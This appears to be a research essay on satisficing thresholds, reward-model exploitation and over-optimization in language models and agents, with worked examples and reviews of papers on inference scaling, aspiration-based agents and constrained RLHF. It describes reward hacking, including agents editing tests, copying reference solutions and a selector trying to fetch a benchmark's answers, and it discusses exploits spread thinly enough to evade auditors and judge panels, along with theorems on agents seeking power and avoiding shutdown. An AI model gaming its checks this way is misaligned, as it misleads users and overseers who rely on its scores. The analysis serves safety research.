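In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Stuart Armstrong (2011) described an agent that aims only for a set level of expected utility. If its utility is the number of paperclips it has made and the level is 9, it stops when it is 90% sure of having made ten. Armstrong argued that if such an agent can rewrite its own program, turning itself into a maximizer is an easy way to reach its target. A maximizer always takes the decision with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so the switch normally can't lower expected utility and may raise it. Armstrong concluded that satisficers may be as dangerous as maximizers unless their programming reliably prevents this change.

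Armstrong's post mentions an example from a reader. A game show contestant with a target of 9 paperclips faces a coin toss. The contestant gets 8 paperclips after losing the toss, but after winning can either accept 9 or refuse them and get 10. A satisficer would accept the 9, so before the toss it expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5 paperclips, which is below its target. A maximizer would hold out for 10, so it expects 9. The satisficer can therefore raise its expected total to the target by becoming a maximizer before the toss.

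Other readers objected that an agent already above its target has no reason to become a maximizer. That objection doesn't apply to the agents in Armstrong's post, which have not yet reached their targets. Another objection was that an agent whose utility stops rising at 9 paperclips values 9 and 10 equally, so it would gain nothing by changing. The reply was that this agent is already maximizing a utility function with a ceiling, and that the remaining disagreement was about words.

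The same discussion raised a problem that matters more for language models. One reader compared a 90% chance of an astronomical number of paperclips with a guaranteed 20. Both options are above the target, so a satisficer is indifferent between them and needs some other way to choose. Maximizers rarely face such ties, but a satisficer faces one whenever two options are good enough. Armstrong later titled a post on the subject *Satisficers' undefined behaviour* (2015).

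A language model writing a single answer can't rewrite itself, but an agent that can query the reward model can do something similar. Suppose it needs a 99.99% chance of clearing the threshold of 0.7 in the three-class example. That takes 88 draws from the base distribution, because 0.9⁸⁸ is just under 0.0001. The agent can then meet the satisficing objective equally well by submitting the first draw that clears the threshold, which is an exploit 1% of the time, or the highest-scoring of the 88, which is an exploit 8.4% of the time.

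The effect also depends on whether the threshold applies to each output or to the average. As a reader of Armstrong's post pointed out, a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips meets an average target of 9, because its expected value is 10, although it will almost certainly produce nothing. In the three-class example, a model that writes exploits half the time and ordinary outputs the other half has an average proxy reward of 0.7 and an average true reward of 0.2. It meets an average target of 0.7, but only half of its outputs clear a per-output threshold of 0.7. An average target also brings back the incentive to find extreme scores, since one very high score can make up for several low ones.

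However, indifference alone does not show that a threshold spreads exploitation. A maximizer always chooses an exploit that scores 1.0 over an honest output that scores 0.8. A system with no preference between them is an improvement unless it breaks ties in favor of exploits. The critic therefore has to show that something else leads the system to exploits. The two candidates are that exploits outnumber honest answers and that honest answers are scarce.

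### Counting outputs

Under the equal-count rule, the exploit share depends on the number of distinct exploits, not on how rarely the base model wrote them. Suppose the three-class example has 1,000 distinct good outputs and 9,000 distinct exploits. The accepted set then has 10,000 members, each with probability 1/10,000, so 90% of the model's outputs are exploits. The average true reward falls to 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, compared with 0.439 for the base model and 0.792 for the base-weighted rule.

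If the outputs within each class are equally likely under the base model, the probabilities change as follows.

| Output | Base probability | Probability under the equal-count rule | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each good output | 0.000099 | 0.0001 | 1.01 times |
| Each exploit | 0.00000011 | 0.0001 | 900 times |

Good outputs hardly gain, while each exploit becomes 900 times more likely, far beyond the tenfold limit for a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1. The KL divergence from the base distribution is 6.1 nats, slightly more than for best-of-1,000, which returns exploits 63% of the time. In this example, a rule that spreads probability evenly over outputs above a threshold does more damage than fairly heavy optimization. Mode-anchored reward augmentation, an existing training method meant to make a model's answers more varied, aims for equal probabilities above a threshold.

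There is reason to expect exploits to outnumber good answers, though this is hard to establish because nobody can list the accepted set. A good answer has to be right throughout, while an exploit may need only one feature that the reward model overrates. If a certain five-token phrase at the start of an answer earned a high score regardless of what followed, then with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, about 3 × 10⁷⁰ different twenty-token outputs would earn that score, nearly all of them nonsense. A real reward model presumably marks down most nonsense, but even if it wrongly accepted only one in 10⁵⁰ of these outputs, about 3 × 10²⁰ exploits would remain.

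Length has a similar effect. If the same fraction of strings cleared the threshold at every length, each additional token would multiply the number of accepted strings by 50,000. The equal-count rule would then almost always produce an output of the maximum length.

Weighting answers by their probability under the base model fully resolves the counting argument. If an exploit has a thousand variants, the base distribution divides the exploit's probability among them, and the total stays the same. Someone who wants more variety than the base model offers could count kinds of answer instead of strings, much as Everitt and colleagues counted separate sets of states. They would then have to decide which answers are of the same kind, and they can't determine that from the reward model.

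### Hard prompts

Base weighting doesn't help if exploits are more common than good answers to begin with, as in the earlier case where they made up 91% of accepted outputs. Write *g* for the base probability of good outputs that clear the threshold and *e* for the base probability of exploits that do. The exploit share under the base-weighted rule is

e/(e + g).

The model writes a good answer less often when the prompt is harder, so *g* falls. But *e* doesn't necessarily fall, because a flattering or padded answer is about as easy to write for a hard question as for an easy one. The table shows increasingly hard prompts, ending with the earlier case, with *e* fixed at 0.001 and the threshold at 0.7.

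| Base probability of good outputs | Average draws to clear the threshold | Exploit share | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.099 | 10 | 1% | 0.79 |
| 0.01 | 91 | 9% | 0.73 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 50% | 0.40 |
| 0.0001 | 909 | 91% | 0.07 |

Users would therefore get the least reliable answers to the questions they most need help with, even though every answer would have a passing score.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this effect in programming in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They studied sampling solutions from a language model until one passes a set of unit tests, which are short automatic checks of what a program does. This is Simon's search with a pass as the threshold, so it follows the base-weighted rule. They drew at least 200 solutions for each problem in the HumanEval benchmark and 50 for each problem in MBPP. They then ran the solutions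 that passed the benchmark's own tests through a much more thorough set. A solution that failed the thorough tests was a false positive, which counts as an exploit even if the model made a mistake.

Weaker models had a larger fraction of false positives among their passing solutions, and the relationship was close to linear across several model families. More sampling can't correct this, because it makes a passing solution easier to find without changing the fraction of passing solutions that are wrong. Some weaker models therefore could not match the accuracy of a single GPT-4o attempt, even with unlimited attempts. Stroebl and colleagues traced most of the effect to problems that had poor tests, so a better scorer would help more than a different sampling method.

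They also worked out how many attempts are worth making when a wrong answer does harm. A correct solution counted as +1, a false positive as −c, and no solution as 0, with *c* ranging from 0 to 8. Even with free computation, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, and for some weak models it was zero. Problems that take many attempts tend to be hard ones, so solutions that pass late are more often wrong. If *s* is the exploit share, returning an accepted output is worthwhile only when 1 − s exceeds cs, or

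s < 1/(1 + c).

When a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the limit is 20%. At the 91% in the table's last row, answering is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does less than a tenth as much harm as a right one does good.

A similar pattern appears in mathematics. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares automatic grading, which accepts a correct final answer, with grading by people who read the solution. Drawing more samples did not close the gap between the two grades. False positives, which are solutions that pass automatic grading but fail human grading, were more common on harder benchmarks. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, general-purpose models produced them much more often than models specialized in mathematics.

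*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) seems to point the other way, warning that stronger models' wrong outputs pass fixed checks more often. The two findings are compatible if the warning concerns how convincing each wrong output is. Suppose all right answers pass. If a weak model is right 30% of the time and 5% of its wrong answers pass, about 10% of its accepted answers are wrong. A strong model that is right 90% of the time might write more convincing errors, 20% of which pass, and still only about 2% of its accepted answers would be wrong. But on prompts where the strong model is also right only 30% of the time, a larger share of its accepted answers would be wrong than of the weak model's. The paper therefore advises developers to remeasure a checker's error rate whenever the model it checks changes.

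Recent evidence from AI agents is more reassuring. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) tested a method in which an agent proposes several actions at each step and a selector model picks one. A judge examined all 2,300 attempts that passed their tasks' checks and labelled only 17, or 0.7%, as reward hacking. No setting had more than three such cases, and the selector did not significantly raise the rate. But the judge was looking for cheating, such as editing the tests, writing to the file that records the reward, or copying the reference solution, so a program with a subtle bug that happened to pass would not count. The result is good evidence that deliberate-looking exploits were rare among accepted attempts, but it does not show how many were wrong in the way that Stroebl and colleagues measured.

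Developers can respond to hard prompts in two ways. One is to set the threshold separately for each prompt, as a quantilizer does. With *q* = 0.1 on the hardest prompt in the table, the top tenth of outputs consists of 1% exploits, 0.1% good outputs and 98.9% ordinary ones, for an average true reward of 0.396. This avoids most of the damage done by the fixed threshold, which averages 0.07, but does not improve on the base model's 0.400.

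The other response, which works only if the developer is willing to return no answer, is to give up after a set number of draws, because a long search is a warning sign. If half of a service's prompts are easy (the first row of the table) and half are hard (the last row), 46% of its answers are exploits when draws are unlimited. With a limit of 50 draws, it still answers 99.5% of the easy prompts but only 5% of the hard ones, and exploits fall to 5.6% of the answers it gives.

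### One exploit or many

A maximizer's exploits may be easy to notice because they recur. A boat that circles in a lagoon does so in every race, and if a model puts the same odd phrase in every answer, anyone who reads ten answers will notice it. The developer can then correct the reward model and retrain. A rule that spreads probability over the accepted set may instead produce many kinds of exploit, each too rare to form a pattern.

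For example, suppose 1% of a model's outputs are exploits, divided equally among 50 kinds. Each kind makes up 0.02% of outputs, so a reader would need about 15,000 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing a particular kind. Fixing that kind would remove only a fiftieth of the exploits.

The same numbers also support an argument for the spread-out model. A maximizer's exploits appear one at a time, because it moves to the next as soon as the developer fixes the last, so working through 50 kinds could take 50 rounds of training. With the spread-out model, a reader needs only about 300 outputs to be 95% sure of seeing some exploit, and an audit of 5,000 would on average turn up 32 of the 50 kinds. Users also see an exploit in 1% of answers instead of all of them. Variety therefore helps auditors who can recognize an exploit when they read one, but hurts those who notice a problem only because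 it keeps recurring.

Some evidence suggests that individual exploits can be recognizable, at least in code. Stroebl and colleagues asked for particular naming conventions, line-by-line comments, and limits on line and function length. False positives met these requirements less well than correct solutions did, for every model and on every measure. An auditor could use untidy code as a reason to look more closely.

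Adding automated judges is less dependable. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* warns that a larger panel can be more likely to accept a wrong answer when its members share blind spots. Suppose each judge has a 60% chance of accepting a convincing but wrong answer. A majority of three judges accepts it 65% of the time, and a majority of nine 73% of the time. Although voting filters out errors that each judge usually catches, it makes the panel more likely to accept those that each judge usually misses. If many kinds of exploit share one persuasive style, they could all get past the same panel.

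Selection can also favor a particular kind of shortcut. In one task in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, the selector chose an action that tried to reach the benchmark's public code repository, on the reasoning that the source code probably defined the expected answer. The claim that a threshold makes exploits more varied, and so harder to fix, is plausible but untested. Neither that experiment nor the programming study compared how many kinds of exploit a maximizer and a threshold rule produce.

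### What the retargetability theorems prove

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proved a result that applies to both satisficers and maximizers. The paper is about whether AI agents tend to gain power and avoid shutdown, but its mathematics covers the more general question of what a decision rule tends to choose when someone keeps the rule fixed and shuffles the outcomes' utilities.

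Their introductory example comes from the video game Pac-Man, where the player can die at once, reach a cherry, or reach an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. A maximizer takes the outcome worth 10, and a satisficer with a threshold of 3 chooses with equal probability between the outcomes worth 10 and 5.

| Rule | Survival more likely | Death more likely | Equally likely |
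|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 4 assignments | 2 assignments | 0 assignments |
| Satisficer, threshold 3 | 2 assignments | 0 assignments | 4 assignments |

Survival does better under both rules because it includes two outcomes and death is only one.

The general theorem compares a small set of outcomes, *A*, with a larger set, *B*, that contains *n* copies of *A*. Each copy is a group of outcomes in *B* that can be swapped with the members of *A* while everything else stays in place. Suppose the rule favors *A* under some assignment of utilities. Swapping the utilities of *A* with those of any copy makes the rule favor *B*, because its choice depends only on the utilities. Turner and Tadepalli proved that these *n* swaps never produce the same assignment twice. So for any starting utilities, the rearrangements under which the rule favors *B* outnumber those under which it favors *A* by at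 least *n* to 1.

To apply this to a language model, let *A* be 1,000 outputs with a high true reward and *B* be 9,000 worthless ones, so *n* is 9, and let the proxy reward serve as the utility. If someone shuffled the proxy rewards at random among the 10,000 outputs, the scores would carry no information about quality. A maximizer and a satisficer would then each choose a worthless output 90% of the time on average.

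This conclusion is weaker than the claim that thresholds spread exploitation. The theorem puts satisficers in the same position as maximizers, not a worse one. It also covers agents that minimize utility, so it can't show that thresholds in particular are harmful.

Turner and Tadepalli proved the result for quantilizers only when the base distribution gives every outcome the same probability, which makes weighting by the base distribution the same as counting outputs. The proof doesn't cover a quantilizer built on a language model, because a language model gives some outputs higher probability than others. They conjectured that the result extends to any base distribution in which every member of *B* is at least as likely as every member of *A*. Even if they are right, that condition fails in the counting example above, where the base model is about 900 times more likely to write any given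 good output than any given exploit. The conjecture would apply only if each exploit were at least as likely as each good output, and such a base distribution would be unsuitable for quantilizing anyway.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that theorems about shuffled rewards assume almost nothing about the people who design the system. The objection mainly targets a 2021 theorem by Turner and other colleagues, which uses the same method of permuting rewards. Thorstad argues that the outcomes that matter are those that follow from the choices designers actually make. A count of all possible reward functions shows at most that designers need to use some judgment. Most of the shuffled assignments would contradict the human preferences on which developers train a reward model.

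Turner and Tadepalli list cases in which their results are not concerning or do not apply, including an AI system whose goals match human interests and a system whose choices don't change when its rewards do. The second case depends on how well training explores. DQN, an early deep reinforcement-learning algorithm, never learned to leave the first room of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, so no change to its rewards could direct it to anything outside that room. Go-Explore, which searches much more widely, probably could be redirected. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will generally be easier to redirect. For a language model, that would mean stronger training can reach exploits that weaker training never finds.

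Thorstad's objection is strongest for outputs like those in the reward model's training data, where human choices shaped the scores. It is weaker for strange outputs that no annotator compared, because their scores are a by-product of training and may be closer to arbitrary. If these outputs clear the threshold, the equal-count rule gives each the same probability as any other output that does. The base-weighted rule seldom returns them, except on hard prompts where few other outputs clear the threshold.

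## The view that a target should be met, not exceeded

A model whose outputs all exploit the reward model still meets the goal "score at least 0.7" every time. Defenders of thresholds rely on the sampling rule to prevent this. A third position is that a task should specify a target value rather than a minimum, and that overshooting it should count as a failure, as it does for a thermostat.

The main research effort built on this idea is SatisfIA, a project led by Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. Its members give AI systems goals called aspirations, which are values or ranges to hit rather than minimums like Simon's aspiration level. For example, a climate-managing system might be asked to keep warming between zero and two degrees without lowering global GDP.

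SatisfIA argues that a satisficer still has an objective of which more is better, and merely stops partway. It is therefore still exposed to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An aspiration is also a target, so the law as worded may apply to it too. But an exact target excludes scores above it. A maximizer meets "at least 0.8" whenever that is possible, but it meets "exactly 0.8" only if 0.8 is the highest score available. Armstrong's satisficer could therefore reach its goal by turning itself into a maximizer, while an agent with an exact target generally could not.

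### Passing a target from step to step

*Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs*, a summary by the project's members, describes the basic algorithm. The agent has a model of its environment and must make the expected total of some quantity equal a set value. In the summary's example, a household robot shops for apples at a market that sells them in packs of three, with a limit of two packs. The robot first works out the lowest and highest average number of apples it could bring home after each action.

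| Action | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the market | 3 | 6 |
| Take public transport (two-thirds chance of arriving before closing) | 2 | 4 |
| Stay home | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the target is 2.5 apples. The robot then repeats four steps:

1. For each action, find the value in its range that is closest to the current target. This gives 3 for walking, 2.5 for public transport and 0 for staying home.
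2. Pick one action whose value is at or below the target and one whose value is at or above it.
3. Choose between the two at random, with probabilities that make their values average out to the target.
4. After acting, set a new target that lies as far along the range now available as the old one lay along the action's range.

If the robot picks walking and staying home in step 2, it walks with probability 5/6 and buys three apples if it walks, for an average of 2.5. If it picks public transport instead, the target is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so on reaching the market the robot sets a new target a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75. It then buys six apples a quarter of the time and three otherwise. It reaches the market two times in three, so the average is again 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5 apples.

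The algorithm guarantees that the expected total equals the target if the model of the environment is correct and the starting target lies within the feasible range. The proof works backward from the end of the task, showing that if the agent meets its target on average from every possible next state, it also does so from the current state. Because step 4 rescales targets linearly, the agent's gain from an action plus its next target averages out to that action's value. Step 3 makes those values average out to the current target. If the task has finitely many states and no loops, repeating the argument leads back to the start.

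A much cruder method has the same guarantee. The agent could toss a weighted coin at the start, then maximize the total if it lands heads and minimize it if it lands tails. The project's members point out that a system using this method to restore the pre-industrial climate might choose at random between causing an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. Their own algorithm usually takes more moderate actions. But when the target lies outside the range of the chosen action, the agent has to aim for one end of that range, and from then on it behaves like a maximizer or a minimizer.

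### Choosing among the ways to meet a target

Usually only one policy, or a few equivalent ones, maximizes a quantity, but many policies achieve a particular average of it. Heitzig (2024), in *Performance and safety criteria, and aspiration intervals*, proposes using this freedom to choose the safer ones. Heitzig sees two problems with picking at random among all the policies that achieve the average, as a quantilizer would: the number of complete policies grows too fast to search, and unsafe policies may not be rare enough for random choice to avoid them. The second problem is similar to the counting argument against the equal-count rule.

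Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, extended the algorithm to several quantities at once. Someone could ask an agent to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for no more than one euro each. The paper proves that the agent's expected totals fall within the requested set, as long as the set contains something feasible. It also suggests criteria for choosing among actions:

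- Low variance, so that the total stays close to its average.
- Low "disordering potential", which is how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it malfunctioned or tried to cause disorder.
- Small KL divergence from a default policy, such as one learned from watching people do similar tasks.

Dima and colleagues advise against fully optimizing any of these criteria, since a safety measure can be exploited like any other measure. They suggest combining the criteria into a penalty and choosing actions at random, with lower-penalty actions more likely.

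### The mixture that meets the target

The three-class example shows how much these extra criteria matter. Suppose the target is an average proxy reward of exactly 0.8. A model that writes only good outputs meets the target and earns a true reward of 0.8. A model whose outputs are two thirds exploits and one third ordinary also meets it, because 2/3 × 1.0 + 1/3 × 0.4 = 0.8. But its true reward is 1/3 × 0.4, or about 0.13, well below the 0.439 that the base model earns before any optimization.

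Exploits score 0.2 above the target and ordinary outputs score 0.4 below it, so any mixture with twice as many exploits as ordinary outputs averages exactly the target. If *e* is the exploit share, then *e*/2 of the outputs are ordinary, the rest are good, and the average true reward is 0.8 − *e*. An exact target excludes the pure maximizer, whose average score would be 1.0, but still allows exploits to make up as much as two thirds of the outputs.

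A limit on the spread of scores excludes the worst mixtures. The variance of the proxy reward in these mixtures is

0.2² × *e* + 0.4² × *e*/2 = 0.12*e*,

so a cap on the standard deviation is also a cap on the exploit share.

| Largest standard deviation allowed | Largest exploit share | Lowest average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 67% | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 33% | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 8.3% | 0.72 |
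| 0.05 | 2.1% | 0.78 |

Another way to limit the spread is to set the target for individual outputs instead of their average. Dima and colleagues allow goals about the probability of an event, so a developer could require that at least 99% of outputs score between 0.75 and 0.85. In the example, this keeps exploits to 1% or less without relying on the base distribution.

Both conditions work only because the exploits score 1.0. If exploits scored 0.8, like the good outputs, a model that wrote only exploits would meet the target with no variance. An upper limit therefore catches only exploits that score above it, and it also rejects honest answers that score that high. An exact target is even worse on a prompt the model can't answer well, because the model can then average 0.8 only by writing exploits two thirds of the time. Since the target is feasible, an algorithm with SatisfIA's guarantee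 would write exploits that often.

Staying close to the base distribution helps less than a limit on spread. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) shows that the highest-entropy way to reach a given expected reward is an exponential rule. Minimizing KL divergence from the base distribution instead leads to the rule already familiar from the KL penalty, with weights π₀(y) exp(λ r(y)). To average 0.8 in the example, λ has to make exploits twice as common as ordinary outputs:

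0.001 × exp(λ) = 2 × 0.9 × exp(0.4λ),

which gives λ ≈ 12.5. The outputs are then 84.4% good, 10.4% exploits and 5.2% ordinary, with an average true reward of 0.70. The base-weighted rule with a threshold of 0.7 has almost the same average proxy reward, 0.802, but only 1% exploits. It does better because it doesn't favor a score of 1.0 over a score of 0.8.

### Learning to hit a target

The algorithm above assumes that the agent can predict the consequences of its actions. Before the project adopted that assumption, Clément Dumas, an intern working with Heitzig, tried to build agents that learn to hit a target by trial and error.

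Dumas started from Q-learning, the algorithm that performed badly in Everitt and colleagues' gridworld. At every step, the first version aimed for a value a fixed fraction λ of the way from the lowest estimate to the highest, instead of picking the action with the highest estimated value. A λ of 0 always minimizes, and a λ of 1 always maximizes. Settings below 1 avoid maximizing, but they don't let anyone choose the result. In one small example the average return was 20λ², so a λ of 0.5 produced 5 rather than 10.

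The next version started from the desired total and updated it along the way. Simply subtracting each reward from the target can leave a target that is impossible to meet. If the target is 10 and the first step gives a reward of 15, the remaining rewards must total −5, which is impossible if none of them can be negative. Dumas therefore used a rescaling step like the one in the apple example, which keeps the target feasible but requires the agent to also learn the lowest and highest feasible totals.

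Dumas tested deep-learning versions in three settings: a repeated choice among slot machines with noisy payouts, a gridworld version of the boat race, and an empty room that the agent had to cross. The results were promising for the slot machines but weaker in the more complex settings. Simple subtraction was more reliable than rescaling, despite its flaw. When Dumas trained the two ends of the range separately, rescaling caught up in the slot-machine and boat-race tests after a million steps, but the agent still did poorly in the empty room.

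Dumas's explanation is that hitting a target takes more accurate estimates than maximizing does. A maximizer only has to identify the best action, so its value estimates can all be wrong as long as their order is right. An agent aiming for 10 has to identify which actions lead to 10. A language model has a similar problem because the zero of a reward model's scale is arbitrary. If every score rose by 0.2, a model aiming for 0.8 would produce outputs that used to score 0.6.

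In one training run, an exact target also didn't prevent maximizing. Whatever its target, the slot-machine agent began by choosing the highest-paying options and overshooting. It then learned to avoid rewards late in each episode to bring the total back down, and gradually settled near the target. If the highest-paying options had been exploits, the agent would have practiced them first.

### From no maximizing to soft maximizing

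The project's main early hypothesis was that no one should allow a very capable AI system to maximize any function of the state of the world. Heitzig's more recent work relaxes this. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an agent that tries to increase people's ability to achieve whatever goals they might have.

Their measure of one person's power takes the probability that the person could achieve each possible goal, raises it to an exponent such as 2, adds up the results, and takes the base-2 logarithm. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2, or one bit of power. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, each with its own two possible outcomes, has log₂(4 × 0.5²), or zero bits. The agent combines these figures across people and over time, giving extra weight to people with little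 power.

"Soft" means that the agent chooses better actions more often but not always, which Heitzig and Potham include to avoid the risks of over-optimization. Their assessment, which they call cautious, is that such an objective might be safer than maximizing utility directly. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) continues this work with an agent that tends to steer toward states where its measure of human power is larger. This later work depends on having found a measure for which more is always better, which aspirations do not require.

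### Holding component rewards at their useful limit

Two methods for language models use thresholds as constraints while maximizing something else. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) come closest to an exact target in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) that combines several rewards, each useful only up to a level they call the proxy point. They train the model to reach each proxy point but not go past it.

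Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording matched the real reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking or informing. They estimated true quality by averaging other automatic measures of wording and variety. When they trained on either reward alone with no KL penalty, this quality score rose and then fell. Because the two rewards are correlated, their best levels when combined differed from their best levels when used separately.

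They then compared ordinary training with four alternatives.

| Method | What training maximizes | Condition on each component reward |
|---|---|---|
| µ-PPO | Closeness to the base model | At least its proxy point |
| ξ-PPO | Closeness to the base model | Exactly its proxy point |
| All-PPO | Weighted sum of the rewards | At most its proxy point |
| PPO-SAT | Nothing else | Penalty for missing its proxy point in either direction |

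The constrained methods train with proximal policy optimization (PPO) and give each reward a weight that changes during training. The weight rises while the reward is below its proxy point and falls once the reward reaches it. In ξ-PPO the weight can become negative, so training pushes an excessive reward back down.

Over five runs of 128,000 steps each, µ-PPO and ξ-PPO had the best quality scores, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. ξ-PPO also held up better than ordinary training when both ran three times as long. Setting its targets 10% too low made quality improve faster at first but level off lower, and setting them 10% too high pushed the rewards past the point where they were useful. The result therefore depends on knowing the proxy points fairly precisely. Finding them took either ten training runs or a search within one run of 256,000 steps, and both methods require the developer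 to measure true quality during training.

The comparison between µ-PPO, which requires rewards to reach "at least" the target, and ξ-PPO, which requires them to match it "exactly", is the closest to a direct test of the two rules. The small difference between them is unsurprising because both methods maximize closeness to the base model, which discourages going past the proxy point even when the rule allows it. An "at least" target is dangerous mainly when nothing else discourages overshooting. With only one reward, the two methods' exact solutions would be identical whenever the base model starts below the target. Under µ-PPO the intent reward did drift past its proxy point, which Moskovitz and colleagues suggest may explain the method's slightly lower quality.

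That shared solution is the exponential rule again, so with a single reward, the target only determines how far the model goes along the path of ordinary KL-penalized training. In the three-class example, the true reward on this path peaks at about 0.70, when the average proxy reward is 0.78 and 8% of outputs are exploits. This is lower than the base-weighted rule's true reward of 0.79, even though the proxy point is perfectly chosen. Constraints have a clearer advantage over early stopping when there are several rewards, because each reward can stop at its own level instead of all stopping at once.

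*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) rebuilt Moskovitz and colleagues' method as a baseline, with a single learned reward model and the most cautious of several estimated proxy points. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledged that the usual convergence guarantee covers the average of all the models produced during training, not the final one, and later papers have worked on this weakness. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) notes that averaging the parameters of a large model isn't practical, and it replaces the changing weight with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average safety cost exceeds its limit. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) seeks a guarantee for the final model. In *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026), training maximizes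 the score from one source of preferences while requiring a minimum average score from a second.

Most of this later work no longer uses exact targets. It uses a constraint to protect one quality, usually safety, while maximizing another. The constraints also apply to averages, so they allow mixtures like the one above. A model can stay within an average safety limit by being very safe on most prompts and very unsafe on a few.

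### Maximizing one reward above floors on the others

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) presents its method, SITAlign, as satisficing. SITAlign maximizes a main reward, such as helpfulness, while keeping others, such as harmlessness, above set thresholds. It works without retraining the model. At each step, it estimates how each of ten candidate next tokens would affect the final value of every reward, then raises the probability of tokens that help the main reward or any reward in danger of missing its threshold.

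The case for thresholds rests on a small experiment. The researchers generated 20 answers per prompt with a 7-billion-parameter model and scored them with a harmlessness reward model whose scores ran from −36 to 0. GPT-4 then classified more than 90% of the answers scoring −12 or higher as harmless, so the researchers argue that pushing the score further is unnecessary. But these answers were generated without optimizing for a score of −12 or higher. Selecting for high scores can raise the proportion of harmful answers among those that pass, so the 90% figure may not hold once the threshold is in use.

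In the main tests, SITAlign had to win or tie against a baseline model half the time on the constrained reward, with GPT-4 as the judge. Its win-or-tie rate for helpfulness was 22.3% higher than that of MOD, which maximizes a weighted sum of rewards, when the constraint was on harmlessness, and about 10% higher when it was on humor. MOD did better on the constrained rewards themselves. Raising SITAlign's threshold made its answers less helpful and improved the constrained reward until that reward leveled off.

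These results show that a threshold can be a good way to trade one quality against another. They provide little evidence about exploits of the main reward, because SITAlign still maximizes helpfulness, restrained only by a KL penalty. In the three-class example, if the proxy reward measured helpfulness and all the outputs were harmless, the harmlessness threshold would have no effect and exploits would become more common as the penalty weakened. The paper leaves open whether satisficing reduces over-optimization.

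## How reward-model errors are distributed above the threshold

In the earlier examples, exploits made up 1% of accepted outputs on an easy prompt and 91% on a hard one, but those figures came from assumed probabilities. With a real reward model, the share depends on how large the reward model's errors are, how often the base model writes outputs that the reward model misjudges, and whether the errors are larger on bad outputs than on good ones.

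### A threshold also selects for error

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, model optimization itself as a threshold. A decision-maker can't observe the goal, so they permit only states whose measured score is at least *c*. Two kinds of failure can arise from this threshold alone.

Regressional failure is the same effect as the winner's curse. When the score is the true quality plus random noise, outputs above *c* are on average worse than their scores suggest. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is also fairly mild, because the accepted outputs can still be better than average.

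Extremal failure occurs when the relationship between score and quality changes at extreme scores. One possible cause is a simple formula fitted to ordinary cases, where the terms it leaves out are too small to notice. Another is a change in conditions, as when the wind exceeds a gauge's range and the gauge starts to read too low. A reward model trained on ordinary answers could misjudge strange ones for either reason.

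Whether a threshold helps despite these errors comes down to two pass rates. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) derives the share of accepted outputs that are truly good when a reward model simply passes or fails each one. Written as odds, the formula is

(odds of good among accepted outputs) = (odds of good in the base distribution) × (pass rate of good outputs) / (pass rate of bad outputs).

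If 10% of the base model's outputs are good, 1,000 outputs contain 100 good ones and 900 bad ones. If half of the good outputs and 5% of the bad ones pass the threshold, 50 good and 45 bad outputs are accepted, so about 53% of accepted outputs are good. Raising the threshold lowers both pass rates, and the share of good outputs rises only if the pass rate of bad outputs falls by a larger proportion.

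### When errors are independent of quality

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward as the true reward *V* plus an error *X* that is independent of *V*. It analyzes how the average true reward among outputs with *V* + *X* ≥ *t* changes as *t* rises. The paper notes that this setup could describe a satisficing agent that picks acceptable actions at random. For a language model, it describes the base-weighted rule.

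How errors are distributed above the threshold depends on the tail of the error, which is the probability F̄(x) that the error exceeds *x*. A distribution is heavy-tailed if exp(sx)F̄(x) grows without limit for every positive *s*, so its tail eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Financial returns are a standard example, whereas normal distributions are light-tailed.

Kwa and colleagues proved a result for each case:

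- **Light tails.** If F̄(t + 1)/F̄(t) approaches zero and the true reward has a finite mean but no upper limit, the average true reward of accepted outputs grows without limit as *t* rises.
- **Heavy tails.** The average true reward of accepted outputs falls back to the base model's average if three conditions hold. The true reward must have a finite mean. The error must be "subexponential", which roughly means that when two independent errors have a very large sum, one of them is almost always responsible for it. And the tail of the true reward must be lighter than the error's by more than a factor of *t*.

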